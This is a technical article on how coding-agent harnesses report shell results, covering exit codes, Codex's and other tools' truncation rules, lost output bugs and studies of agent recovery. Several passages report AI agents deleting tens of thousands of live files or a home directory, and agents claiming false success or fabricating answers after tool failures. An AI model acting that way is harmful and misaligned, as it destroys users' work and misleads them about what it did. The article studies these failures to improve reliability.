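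In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) express such a check as a condition *C*(*S*′) on the state *S*′ after the action, which equals 1 only if every intended effect is present. For an invoice, the row must exist and have the right invoice number and amount, because checking only that the row exists would also accept a half-written record. Someone has to write these conditions for each kind of task.

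Their checks can also return "unknown". Some online services take a moment to show a change, so an agent that checks too soon may see the old state and repeat an action that already worked. This matters less for a local folder than for cloud services, which agents often manage from a terminal. Their harness therefore waits after an unclear response, checks the state, and repeats the action only if its effect is missing.

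In 300 simulated runs with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, this method greatly reduced duplicate actions, such as sending a customer two welcome messages, but the task success rate stayed about the same. The comparison favours the method because the baseline agent was instructed to retry failed calls without checking anything.

### Do agents do better with these remedies?

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) found an improvement in success in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. They gave four agents 30 multi-step tasks with real files, databases, a local web server and a restricted shell, and deliberately introduced faults into the tools. Over 2,100 runs, the agents recovered correctly in only 19% to 68% of cases, depending on the agent. In 6% to 26% of runs, they stated a wrong answer as fact. Typically, an agent accepted faulty data the first time it appeared and based its answer on it.

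A monitor that checked the tools' structured output and sent the agent instructions on what to correct raised correct recovery from 45.6% to 56.3% and reduced fabricated answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. The gain is useful, but the agents still failed to recover in more than two-fifths of the runs. The monitor would probably make less difference in ordinary work, where most commands work properly, because every run in the study contained a fault.

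Yang and colleagues tested a more detailed status report on tasks in which a command prompts for an answer before acting. Their tool, Receipt, keeps the command's input open and reports what the process is waiting for. Across five models, there were 9 false claims of success with Receipt, compared with 34 when the input was closed, and Receipt used 24.4% fewer tokens than a plain terminal. In a commercial product, its checks took a median of at most 0.54 milliseconds per shell call.

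Neither experiment isolates the effect of adding an exit-status field. Receipt addresses cases where that field would mislead. In one example, a database migration script gets no response to its prompt because the input is closed, then drops the database and returns zero. The agent reports that the rows are still present, and an exit-status field would have made it more confident in that false claim.

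Checking the result also helps in work unrelated to the file system. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents built shapes in computer-aided design software. Without verification, in 22 of 156 attempts the agent said it was done but had produced a valid shape that failed at least one requirement. With two versions of verification, the count fell to 5 and 4.

### When every deletion succeeds

A command can also run as written, correctly return an exit code of zero and still do serious damage. In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live Windows project in 103 seconds. The project's software analysed historical stock-options data, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. Antipov (2026) gives the fullest account in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*.

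The developer had asked the agent to refresh a mirror, or second copy, of the project. An existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like folders but lead to another location on the disk. Deleting the junctions themselves would have been harmless, but the script followed them into the live project and deleted what it found there.

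Its log recorded 55,550 deleted files. According to the developer, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and 48,218 to the live project, including parts of the `.git` directory. The agent then told the developer to stop and read, and said that it had broken something, but the script had already finished. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the developer has since deleted the original Reddit post.

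If the account is right, the deletions succeeded, so the exit status would not have shown a problem. Checking afterwards that the old mirror was gone could have passed too. The agent was wrong about what the folders were, so it needed to check them *before* deleting anything. `dir /AL /S` lists the links and junctions below a folder. A dry run that only printed the files to delete might not have been enough, because a file reached through a junction appears to have a path inside the mirror. The script would have had to work out each file's real location. Even a test for links can miss junctions. Python's `os.path.islink` returns false for them, and Python 3.12 added `os.path.isjunction` to detect them.

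Some automatic checks before a command runs would also have missed this. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a program that examines shell commands for bad syntax, missing programs and invalid options. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid ones. But such a program would not catch a valid deletion script aimed at the wrong files, or Gupta's `move`, because neither contains an error of these kinds.

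A check that reads the current state and applies a rule has a better chance. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested this on simulated airline customer service, where the booking tools accepted changes that the airline's policy forbade and returned no error. Read-only checks before each change raised the success rate of GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, from 29.6% to 42.0%. For the mirror, the rule could forbid deleting anything whose real location is outside the mirror folder.

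That rule only works if the agent has the right folder. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports another case, in which the agent mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it. If the agent had set its own boundary, every file in the home directory would have been inside it, so the user or the harness has to set the boundary. Claude Code has a built-in sandbox that restricts which files its commands can reach, but Antipov points out that it doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows. The developer who lost the 48,218 files also had no up-to-date copy in a remote repository.

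## Codex and the missing middle of long output

The problems in the website task and Gupta's session came from commands that print little or nothing when they succeed. Commands that print a lot cause a different problem, because their output can be truncated. OpenAI's Codex CLI, the command-line version of Codex, is a good example of how truncation rules develop, because its code is public and OpenAI's developers have revised the rule several times since the tool's release in April 2025.

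### The first rule and an empty listing

At first, Codex kept the beginning of a command's output, up to 10 KB or 256 lines, whichever came first. It ignored everything after that and added a notice.

One of Codex's developers noticed that `ls -R`, which lists a directory and everything below it, sometimes returned no file names. The description of the fix, *include fractional portion of chunk that exceeds stdout/stderr limit*, shows that the model received only the notice `[Output truncated: too many lines or bytes]` and an exit code of zero.

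This happened because a program's output arrives in chunks, and Codex added each chunk's size to a running total before deciding whether to keep the chunk. If the first chunk went over a limit, Codex threw away the whole chunk and ignored the rest of the output. The same code would have lost text in less extreme cases too. If a command sent 6 KB and then another 8 KB, the model would have received only 6 KB, although the limit allowed 10 KB. Chunk boundaries depend partly on timing, so the model could have received different amounts of output from the same command on different runs.

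The exit code was correct because `ls` had succeeded. Without the notice, the result would have looked like the listing of an empty directory. The developer asked Codex to write the fix, which keeps as much of the oversized chunk as fits.

### Keeping both ends

Keeping only the beginning of the output works badly for commands that report their result at the end, as most test programs and compilers do. By August 2025, Codex was showing the model the first 128 lines and the last 128, still within about 10 KB, and marking the gap with a notice such as `[... omitted 42 of 298 lines ...]`.

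That autumn, *fix: exec commands that blows up context window* extended the rule to error messages. Users had seen errors saying their input exceeded the context window when 76% of the window was still free. One of the tests added with this change shows why the end of the output is worth keeping. A script prints 500 long lines to standard error and then tries to write a file in a sandbox that forbids writing. The shortened text has to include the system's refusal, such as "Permission denied", which comes after the 500 lines. Keeping only the beginning would have filled the space with the repeated line and dropped the reason for the failure.

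According to a comment in the same code, the limit applies only to the text prepared for the model. Other programs connected to Codex, such as the user's interface, still receive the full stream. A user could therefore see an error that the model never received and wonder why the agent was ignoring it.

In November 2025, the software developer Mario Zechner complained about Codex's truncation rule on X: "No wonder poor GPT is slow going in circles". Tim Kellogg discussed the complaint in a thread, *codex truncated tool calls*, and wasn't sure how much the truncation mattered in practice. According to Kellogg, GPT-5 in Codex already tends to limit how much it reads, using commands like `sed -n 10,20p` to print a few lines of a file at a time.

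Neither offered counts. Kellogg's point is fair for reading files, where the agent can choose a range and then ask for the next one. It applies less well to a build or a test run, where the agent doesn't know beforehand how much the command will print or which lines will matter.

Kellogg also passed on an explanation for the low limit. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, wasn't public for these models, and getting an exact count from OpenAI's servers was too slow, so Codex stayed well below the maximum. This probably wasn't the whole reason, because OpenAI's developers had already added a local tokenizer to one of Codex's command tools in October.

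### A build log with its first error at line 1,900

Suppose a build script contains these three lines:

```
make app
make docs
echo "Done"
```

A build script prints 5,000 lines. At line 1,900 of the output, the compiler reports an error in the program, and `make app` stops. The script then builds the documentation successfully and prints "Done". Its exit status is zero because the last command, `echo`, succeeded.

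With 128 lines from each end, the model sees 256 of the 5,000 lines, or 5.1%. The error is in the missing part, lines 129 to 4,872. If lines average more than 40 bytes, the model sees even less, because the 10 KB limit can't hold all 256. At a more typical 60 bytes, about 170 lines fit, or 3.4% of the log.

The next table compares four ways of showing the log. The last column assumes the script begins with `set -e`, which makes the shell stop at the first failed command, so the log ends just after line 1,900.

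| Text shown to the model | Script that carries on | Script that stops at the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| First 256 lines | Normal progress and no result | Normal progress and no result |
| Last 256 lines | Documentation messages and "Done", which looks like success | The error |
| First 128 and last 128 lines | A normal start, a gap of 4,744 lines and "Done", which looks like success | A normal start, a gap and the error |
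| Lines containing "error" | The error, among any harmless matches | The error, among any harmless matches |

When the script continues after an error, keeping both ends of the output is arguably the most misleading choice. The beginning alone at least leaves the result open, but a normal start followed by "Done" and a successful exit status suggests that everything worked. The notice is the only warning, and it gives only the number of missing lines, so a long but successful build would produce the same kind of notice.

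Searching the log for "error" finds line 1,900, but it also matches "0 errors", source files with names like `error_handler.c`, and every compiler command that includes the option `-Werror`. It misses failures that use other words, such as "undefined reference" from a linker or "Killed" when the machine runs out of memory. The search is still useful for finding a place in the log, because `grep -n 'error:' build.log` returns the line number of each match and the agent can then print the lines around it.

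This only works if the script's output went to a file. Otherwise the agent has to run the script again. Rerunning this build would probably reveal the error, because `make` skips the parts it has already built and would soon reach the file that failed. A test suite or a clean build would print all its lines again, and the harness would cut them in the same place.

Real build logs often contain more than one error, so the agent is more likely to see at least one. If ten errors were scattered at random through the 5,000 lines, there would be a 41% chance that at least one fell in the visible 5.1%. The chance of seeing the first error would be only 23%, and that is usually the one to fix, since it often causes the later ones. Errors also tend to cluster, so the real odds could be worse.

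The easiest fix in this example is `set -e`. It puts the error at the end of the log, where Codex's rule keeps it, and makes the script return a non-zero status.

### From lines to tokens

Later in November 2025, *Move shell to use truncate_text* removed the 256-line limit from ordinary shell commands and replaced the fixed 10 KB limit with a configurable one, set in bytes or tokens. Codex still kept the beginning and end of the output. It estimated one token for every four bytes to avoid running a tokenizer.

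The notice changed as well. In one test, the output has 2,000 lines and the limit is 2,500 tokens, or 10,000 bytes. The model receives 6.7% of the text, with the marker `…34723 tokens truncated…` in the middle. A header gives the total number of lines, but the model can no longer see how many are missing. To request the missing part by line number, it has to estimate where the gap begins and ends.

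OpenAI didn't update all of its instructions to the models at the same time. In the prompt for GPT-5.1, it still warned that Codex would cut command output after 10 KB or 256 lines, "regardless of the command used", and told the model to read files in chunks of at most 250 lines. An OpenAI developer, dylan-hurd-oai (2025), removed both statements on 12 December. Until then, a model that followed the prompt was working from false information about the harness. The effect was probably small, perhaps some extra calls to read a file that would have fitted in one.

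Around the turn of the year, *feat: add head-tail buffer for unified_exec* changed how Codex's newer command tool stores output before applying the token limit. The tool temporarily holds output in a fixed-size buffer, which previously kept only the latest output once full. The buffer now reserves half its space for the beginning of the output and half for the end. In one test, a ten-character buffer receives `0123456789` and then `a`, and returns `012346789a`, with no marker where the 5 was dropped.

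If the remaining text is still too long, the later step shortens it again and adds the usual notice. The number of missing tokens in that notice covers only text that was still in the buffer, so it may be too low for extremely long output.

Codex also has to divide limited space between standard output and standard error. *Fix: cap aggregated exec output consistently* (Bediako, 2026) gave a third of the space to standard output and two-thirds to standard error when both were long, and kept the beginning of each. Favouring standard error usually protects error messages, but some programs, such as the Python test program pytest, report failures on standard output.

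### The settings of 2026

Codex's limit now depends on the model. For GPT-5.3-Codex it is 10,000 tokens, or about 40,000 bytes. That is roughly four times the original limit, but only 3.7% of the model's 272,000-token context window. Users can change it with the `tool_output_token_limit` setting.

The model also has some control over how much output it receives. *chore: align unified_exec* gave the newer command tool an optional `max_output_tokens` argument, which lets the model request a limit for a single command. *Add model-controlled truncation for code mode results* added a similar option to "code mode", in which the model writes a short program that calls several tools. The default limit there is again 10,000 tokens, applied to the program's overall output.

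A model that expects a long build log could request more output, but it has to do so before seeing the log, and a large request may not take full effect. In the November 2025 code, Codex shortened each result again when adding it to the conversation history, allowing only 20% more than the configured limit. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, a request for 75,000 would still have left the model with about 12,000.

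Another change, *Move exec command truncation into ExecCommandToolOutput*, put the exit code and the original token count in the same result as the shortened output. The model can then use the length of the full output to decide whether the visible part is enough. In the build example, the result would show that the model had received about 10,000 of 75,000 tokens, though the exit code would still be zero.

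Version 0.152.0, released on 1 September 2026, added separate limits for individual tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to outside services. Before that, one limit covered everything. *Codex CLI v0.152.0 Stable* (2026), an article on an independent website about Codex, argues that a search through a large code base may need 80,000 tokens to return all its matches, while a list of chat channels needs only a few thousand. These are the article's suggestions, not OpenAI's defaults. The new setting doesn't cover shell commands, so the general limit still applies to build logs.

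### Cutting rules in seven harnesses

Other harnesses differ more in how much output they keep than in their basic approach. The table lists default rules from the tools' code and settings, with the year of each version. Developers change these defaults often, so the 2025 entries may be out of date. The last column applies each rule to the build log, assuming 60 bytes per line, or 300,000 bytes in total.

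| Harness | Year | Limit for one command | What the model receives | Lines of the build log shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.3-Codex) | 2026 | 10,000 tokens, about 40,000 bytes | Beginning and end, half each | First 333, last 333 |
| Claude Code | 2026 | 30,000 characters for shell commands, 50,000 for other tools | A file path and the first 2,000 bytes | First 33 |
| Gemini CLI | 2026 | 40,000 characters | A file path, with 20% of the space for the beginning and 80% for the end | First 133, last 533 |
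| OpenHands | 2025 | 30,000 characters | Beginning and end, half each | First 250, last 250 |
| SWE-agent | 2025 | 100,000 characters | Beginning only | First 1,666 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 2025 | 10,000 characters | Beginning and end, half each | First 83, last 83 |
| Terminus 2 | 2025 | 10,000 bytes of terminal text | Beginning and end, half each | First 83, last 83 |

None of the seven would show line 1,900. SWE-agent comes closest, but it omits the end, so it would show neither the error nor "Done". That may be safer here, because an agent with no result has a reason to keep looking. Keeping the end is better when a script stops at its first failure. The five harnesses that do so would show the error, while SWE-agent would still miss it by more than 200 lines.

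Claude Code shows the least text but, like Gemini CLI, saves the complete output to a file, so the agent can search it without running the command again. Claude Code also limits the tool results in one message to a combined 200,000 characters, because an agent can run several tools at once, and results just under the individual limit could add up to a very long prompt.

Saving the output is only useful if the harness does it whenever it cuts something. According to a reply in *The 20k-40k character loss zone for the Shell tool*, Cursor's command-line tool in 2026 cut shell output at 20,000 characters but created a file only above 40,000, so it did not save the text it cut from output between those lengths.

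When SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent cut output, they also include advice to try a command that prints less or to redirect the output to a file, whereas Codex's marker gives only the amount missing. The advice adds a few dozen tokens each time, and most commands print far too little to trigger it.

### Would larger limits help?

A larger limit would help with output that is slightly too long, but the build log would need a much larger one. A rule that divides its space evenly would need room for 1,900 lines in the first half, or 228,000 bytes in total, which is 57,000 tokens by Codex's estimate. That is over a fifth of GPT-5.3-Codex's context window. Codex would also resend that text with every later query, as Bolin describes, until something removed it. Searching a saved log would return the error in a few dozen tokens.

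The best-known experiment on how much text to show an agent tested a file viewer. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) varied how much of a file the viewer showed an early coding agent at once. They used GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bugs and feature requests from open-source Python projects.

| File viewer | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 30 lines at a time | 14.3% |
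| 100 lines at a time | 18.0% |
| Whole file | 12.7% |

The agent did worse with the whole file than with either window. The difference between 100 lines and the whole file was 16 tasks out of 300, which is enough to take seriously but not enough to establish an ideal size. GPT-4 Turbo also handled long text much worse than current models do, so this result isn't a reason to recommend 100 lines in 2026. And an agent with a viewer can scroll to lines it hasn't seen, but no agent can scroll to the middle of a build log that its harness has discarded.

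More recent evidence suggests that the answer depends on the size of the model's context window. Lewis's *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) tested shortening older tool results as the window filled up. This roughly doubled the share of previously failing tests that the agent got to pass when the window was small, but made almost no difference when it was large. The result suggests that extra text does the most harm when space is short, though the experiment didn't test a limit on new output.

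A direct test of two output limits on current models was inconclusive about whether the lower limit raises or reduces cost. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) used deepagents, a harness that works with models from several companies and by default cuts tool output at 100,000 bytes. Arjmandi lowered the limit to 30,000 bytes on 12 repository tasks and ran each task once with Claude Opus 4.8 and once with GPT-5.5. Compared with the main study, the average cost per run fell by $0.25 for Opus (95% CI −$0.70 to +$0.22) and rose by $0.30 for GPT-5.5 (95% CI −$0.43 to +$1.13).

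The runs also took place on a different day from the main study, with fewer running at once and only one attempt at each task. A more serious problem is that the lower limit may never have taken effect. The logs kept only a 2,000-character preview of each tool result, so Arjmandi could not tell whether any of the thousands of results had exceeded 30,000 bytes. If none did, the two settings were identical in practice.

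The first version of the paper, in August 2026, had nevertheless treated the unchanged costs and token counts as evidence that truncation did not explain the cost differences between harnesses. Arjmandi withdrew that conclusion in September, after also finding an error in how the study counted tokens. The revised paper recommends logging the original length of every tool result and whether the limit applied. Codex's newer result format already includes the original token count, so a similar experiment on Codex could at least show which outputs the limit had shortened.

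## Lost output and unread notices in goose, Cursor and other tools

Codex deliberately hides the middle of a long build log and adds a notice. Harnesses also lose output through bugs, as Codex did when it returned an empty listing for `ls -R`. An agent can check which directory it is in, but it can do little about a harness that drops text or puts it in the wrong place.

Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026) sorts more than 3,800 public bug reports about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI and finds terminal problems in 14% and command failures in 12.7%. These are shares of bug reports, not of commands, and some terminal problems probably affect only what the user sees.

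### A notice in the wrong field

goose is an open-source coding agent. When a command prints more than 50 kB or 2,000 lines, goose saves the full output to a temporary file and gives the model a preview. Until March 2026 it added a notice to the preview text, with the file's path and advice to read it with `head`, `tail` or `sed`. It then put everything into the standard-output field of a structured result, roughly like this:

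```
{"stdout": "(preview) [Full output saved to /tmp/... Read it with head, tail, or sed]"}
```

The developer jeffa-block explains in *fix: deliver truncation notice as separate content block* that the model mistook the truncation notice for command output and ignored it. That was a reasonable reading, since programs often print similar messages. For example, npm ends many failed runs with the path to a complete log. Developers also generally want models to be wary of instructions in command output, because an attacker could have planted them.

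goose now sends the notice as a separate message, and the standard-output field contains only the command's own text. On Windows, the notice suggests PowerShell commands, since `head`, `tail` and `sed` are normally missing there. The maintainers merged the change on 26 March 2026 after all 34 of the updated tests passed. Those tests check goose's code, and jeffa-block gives no figures for how often models opened the file before or after the fix, so the diagnosis is plausible but unmeasured.

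OpenAI's Codex, which reviews changes to goose automatically, pointed out a remaining problem. The preview combines standard output and standard error, but if both are too long, goose lists a separate file for each before the combined file. Suppose a build prints 3,000 lines of progress to standard output and 2,500 lines of warnings to standard error, with one error among the warnings. An agent that opens the first file and searches for "error" finds nothing, and may conclude that the build worked. Codex suggested listing the combined file first or leaving out the other two. The public discussion shows no reply.

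### The gap between 20,000 and 40,000 characters

Cursor's command-line tool had a more basic fault, the gap between its limits for cutting output (20,000 characters) and for saving it (40,000):

| Length of output | Shown to the model | Saved to a file | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 characters | All of it | No | Nothing |
| 30,000 characters | 20,000 | No | 10,000 |
| 50,000 characters | 20,000 | Yes | Nothing |

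Longer output loses more text, up to 20,000 characters, but nothing is lost once the output passes 40,000. An agent could therefore learn more from a command by making it print more than 40,000 characters.

A user reported the gap in a June 2026 version of Cursor. In a reply in *The 20k-40k character loss zone for the Shell tool*, someone apparently on Cursor's staff confirmed it but gave no date for a fix, and suggested redirecting output to a file or shortening it with `head`. Redirecting is safer because it keeps the command's exit status.

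This user's agents evidently knew that text was missing, since they complained that they couldn't see it. They could get it only by running the command again with its output redirected. Rerunning is harmless for a search, but risky for a database migration and possibly useless for a test that fails only sometimes. The user also guessed that many cases would be one-off commands, which are hard to cover with an instruction written in advance.

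The obvious fix is to use the same limit for cutting output and saving it. Gemini CLI already did this for shell commands, and *feat(core): truncate large MCP tool output* (SandyTao520, 2026) extended the rule to MCP tools.

The agent also has to be able to read the saved file. In an unconfirmed report, *MCP file-read tool endlessly chains temp files for large outputs*, a Cursor user described a custom tool that returned the contents of several files at once. The user said Cursor saved the tool's long result to a new file, and when the agent used the same tool to read that file, Cursor saved the result to another one. A file reader that takes a starting line and a limit, like the one in Vercel's tutorial, should avoid this loop.

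### Output without a final newline

Many harnesses keep one shell open for the whole session, so that a `cd` or a variable carries over to the next command. The harness then needs a way to tell when each command has ended. gptme, another open-source agent, has the shell print a marker after every command:

```
your_command_here
echo "ReturnCode:$? END_OF_COMMAND_OUTPUT"
```

This works if the command's output ends with a newline. `printf "yes"` prints no newline, so the marker lands on the same line:

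```
yesReturnCode:0 END_OF_COMMAND_OUTPUT
```

gptme treated the whole line as the marker and threw away the `yes`. The model received empty output and an exit status of zero. Bob (2026), in *The Silent Data Loss Bug in Agent Shell Tooling*, found the bug after it had gone unnoticed for months. (Bob writes as an autonomous agent.) One of gptme's tests already covered this case, but its check was too loose to catch the missing text. Bob's fix takes 11 lines of code and keeps whatever comes before the marker.

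Bob gives the hypothetical example of a configuration file that contains only the word `production`, with no newline after it. The agent would see an empty file and might use the default settings. Bob reports no actual damage. Judging from the code, a longer file would lose only its last line, which could be harder to notice because a list of ten servers, for example, would look like a complete list of nine.

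In LangChain, a library for building agents, a missing newline caused the opposite mistake. LangChain looked for its end-of-command marker only at the start of a line, so when a command's output didn't end with a newline, it missed the marker and kept waiting. In *ShellSession times out when stdout has no trailing newline*, the user nu1lx ran a `printf` command that should finish almost instantly, but LangChain reported a timeout and returned no output or exit status. nu1lx included code that reproduces the bug and proposed a fix, but the public discussion doesn't show whether LangChain adopted it.

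A false timeout can do more harm than a missing word. Replies from web services often have no final newline, so a `curl` request that creates an invoice could succeed but appear to time out. An agent that retried it would create a second invoice.

### Commands that seem to finish too early or never

GitHub Copilot's agent has had both problems, according to a user report titled *Copilot does not detect terminal command has completed*. Sometimes a command printed output in the terminal but the agent received nothing. It then assumed it had made a mistake and could undo correct code. At other times the agent kept waiting after the command had finished, sometimes for hours, until the user pressed Enter.

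Dozens of people replied, many with similar problems. A maintainer eventually traced the fault to old versions of powerlevel10k, a shell prompt theme, and wrote that updating it would fix the problem for most people. That confirms one cause, but some users had the same symptoms without the theme, in plain Bash or in another editor, PyCharm.

The theme, the shell and the editor might each work well separately, so it is hard to say which was at fault. For this reason, *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the ToolUniverse tool collection, argues for testing the whole chain from agent to tool.

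One user found that adding `; echo ""` to every command solved the problem, apparently because it forced a new line at the end. But the added `echo` hides the exit status of a failed command. Another user redirected the output of `go test` to a file and had the agent read the file, which keeps the exit status.

Cursor users have reported commands that seemed to finish too early. In *Agent exits terminal before any output is returned on first call*, a user wrote that this happened to the first command in about half of new chats, and gave an example in which the agent treated a build as complete while the build tool, Bazel, was still running. In *Terminal Command Tool Prematurely Reports Completion*, a user wrote that Cursor often interrupted commands that took more than five seconds. Neither thread includes confirmation from Cursor. Unfinished commands are fairly common, judging from Yang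 and colleagues' count of unfinished calls in Terminal-Bench runs.

If an agent treats an unfinished build as complete, it may test the old version of the program, see no change and conclude that its edit didn't work. It might then revert the edit.

In a third Cursor report, *Bug: Terminal stdout stream silently truncating JSON output*, the agent received only the first 203 characters of a result that was complete in an ordinary terminal. Restarting Cursor fixed the problem. Someone who replied suspected the state of the shell session and asked for more details, but the cause remains unknown. A parser will reject JSON that is missing its closing bracket, but a shortened list of files can look complete.

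### Does an explicit signal help?

Two experiments suggest that models respond much better to a failure reported explicitly in the result than to one they have to infer. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave six models multi-step tasks with simulated tools, such as a file system and a travel-booking service, and introduced one fault per run. Some faults produced an explicit error, such as a timeout. Others silently changed the result, for example by altering a number or dropping an item from a list.

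The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error, 58.8% of runs with a silent change and 26.8% of runs with no fault. Compared with the no-fault runs, explicit errors raised the rate by 64.5 percentage points and silent changes by 32. Telling the agent in the prompt to check every result didn't improve detection. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3, and the strongest current models may do better.

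*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Gemini 2.5 Flash had to request a value from a tool that never returned a usable one. The model always reported the failure honestly when the result had the status `error`, but when the status was `ok` and the value had been replaced by `[REDACTED]`, 45.3% of its answers were dishonest. By the study's definition, a dishonest answer invented a value, repeated a placeholder as if it were the answer, or gave a false reason for not answering.

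With the same prompt, only 3.5% of answers to truncated results were dishonest. That is encouraging, but the cut always came before the requested value, so the value was visibly missing. A shortened build log that ends in "Done" is a harder case because it appears to contain the answer.

Requiring the model to write `OK` or `FAILED` before its answer reduced the overall rate of dishonest answers from 14.10% to 0.87%. In that experiment the model had to infer the status, but a harness can usually report directly whether it has cut the output or stopped waiting for a command.

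### A better command result

A good result separates the command's output from the information the harness adds about it. The sample below does this for the build from the previous section, in which `make app` failed but the script continued. The field names, file names and error text are invented.

```
{
  "state": "exited",
  "exit_code": 0,
  "stdout": "cc -c main.c\n...\nDone\n",
  "stdout_truncated": true,
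  "stdout_shown": "lines 1-80 and 4919-4998",
  "stdout_total_lines": 4998,
  "stdout_total_bytes": 299880,
  "stderr": "app.c:212: error: 'total' undeclared\nmake: *** [app.o] Error 1\n",
  "stderr_truncated": false,
  "full_output": "/tmp/agent/run-17.log"
}
```

`state` could also be `running` or `timed_out`, in which case the exit code would be empty. The file in `full_output` contains both streams in roughly the order the lines arrived, which avoids the problem Codex found in goose. The extra fields use fewer than 100 tokens by Codex's estimation method, and the harness can leave most of them out when it hasn't cut any output.

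Separating the streams helps here. Compilers and `make` normally send errors to standard error, which is only two lines long in this build, so the error reaches the model even though the exit code is zero. Separation would help less in a build with thousands of warnings.

The fields also have to be correct. LangChain's result already had separate fields for the exit status and the timeout, but both were wrong in nu1lx's example. Counting the bytes as they arrive, before looking for the marker, would catch some of these bugs. In gptme's case, the harness would have counted three bytes of output but passed on none.

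The official formats cover only part of this. OpenAI defines a result format for its shell tool, which developers can also use with their own harness. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the protocol's specification, covers all kinds of tools and leaves most details to the tool's developer.

| Information | OpenAI's shell tool | Model Context Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Output and error text | Separate fields | No set fields |
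| Exit status | A number | Only `isError`, true or false |
| Timed out | Yes | No set field |
| Still running | No | No set field |
| Truncated | Only the maximum length | No set field |
| Total size | No | No set field |
| Location of the rest | No | An optional link |

OpenAI also advises developers to return any partial output after a timeout and to keep the output of failed commands. "Timed out" can be ambiguous, even in OpenAI's own sample code. The Ruby sample stops the whole group of processes, but the Python sample stops only the shell, so a program the shell started can keep running past the limit.

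MCP's `isError` can't distinguish a `grep` that found nothing from a `grep` that couldn't open the file. But MCP also lets a tool return structured data with any fields its developer chooses, so the sample above would fit. Developers would be wise to put the truncation flag in that data even if the harness also sends a separate notice, as goose now does, because a program that passed only the structured data to the model would drop the notice.

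Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends filters, pagination and sensible size limits, but doesn't prescribe a format because the best structure varies with the task and the agent. It advises developers who truncate output to include helpful instructions, such as making several narrow searches instead of one broad one. goose's old notice arguably followed this advice, since it gave the file's path and the commands for reading it. The paper doesn't cover where to put the notice.

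ToolRegistry's *Result Size Management* describes a small open-source library that puts a header above each shortened result, with the original size and an identifier for the stored copy. Storage is off by default, and unless the developer turns it on, the header still shows the original size but the model has no saved copy to read.

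## Whether agents ask for the rest

A truncation notice helps only if the agent then fetches the missing text. Two studies seem to disagree about whether agents do. *Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) found no request for a second page in its logs. *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) found that agents usually followed a truncation notice with a narrower query.

Pagination means asking for the next part of the same result, such as lines 501 to 1,000 of a log, while narrowing means making a more specific request, such as searching the log for one file name. An agent can do a lot of one and none of the other, so both findings could be right.

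### How often agents meet a cut

Kumar and Pandey analysed 600 runs from *Open-SWE-Traces* (Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of 207,489 coding-agent runs in nine programming languages. They took 150 runs from each combination of harness (OpenHands or SWE-agent) and open-weight model (Qwen3.5-122B or MiniMax-M2.5).

Most observations were short, with a median of 118 to 286 tokens, depending on the pairing, and a 90th percentile of 749 to 1,258. The longest in each pairing ranged from 12,854 to 33,494 tokens. Large build logs, the usual reason given for shortening output, were around the 99th percentile. More than half of the text came from edits, because the editing tool prints the changed part of the file back to the agent. An edit returned 787 tokens on average, compared with 294 for reading a file or running a command.

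These are sizes after any truncation, but truncation can't explain the low median. Kumar and Pandey found truncation notices in only 518 of 56,164 observations (0.92%), though 367 of the 600 runs (61%) had at least one.

This follows from the length of the runs, which averaged 94 observations. If each observation has an independent 0.92% chance of a cut, the chance of at least one cut in *n* observations is

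1 − (1 − 0.0092)ⁿ.

For *n* = 94 this gives 58%, close to the actual 61%.

Everyday sessions are often much shorter. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) covers about 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions from one week in June 2026. The median session had 13 tool calls, and a tenth had more than 111. At the same rate of cuts, about 11% of sessions with 13 calls and 64% of sessions with 111 calls would contain at least one cut. These are rough guesses, since Copilot has its own output limits and the study's data included metadata but not the output.

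### What agents did after a notice

Kumar and Pandey split the 518 notices into those that included advice, such as searching with `grep -n`, and those that only said output had been cut. They then classified the agent's next tool call. The counts below are calculated from their percentages, and the 95% intervals assume that the notices are independent.

| Notice | Cases | Next call narrowed the query | Share | 95% interval |
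|---|---|---|---|---|
| With advice | 468 | 360 | 76.9% | 73–81% |
| Marker only | 50 | 22 | 44.0% | 31–58% |

The second group is small, so its true rate could be anywhere from about a third to well over half. The 518 notices came from 367 runs, so at least 151 came in a run that already had one. Because the notices weren't fully independent, both intervals should be somewhat wider. Even so, the 33-point gap is unlikely to be chance.

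It is harder to tell whether the advice caused the gap, because Kumar and Pandey don't break the two groups down by harness or tool. SWE-agent's standard notice for long shell output includes advice, while OpenHands has a function that simply removes the middle of a long observation. Several coding agents also use a file viewer that cuts at 16,000 characters and recommends `grep -n`, the advice Kumar and Pandey give as their example. Most of the notices with advice may well have come from files, and most of the bare markers from command output.

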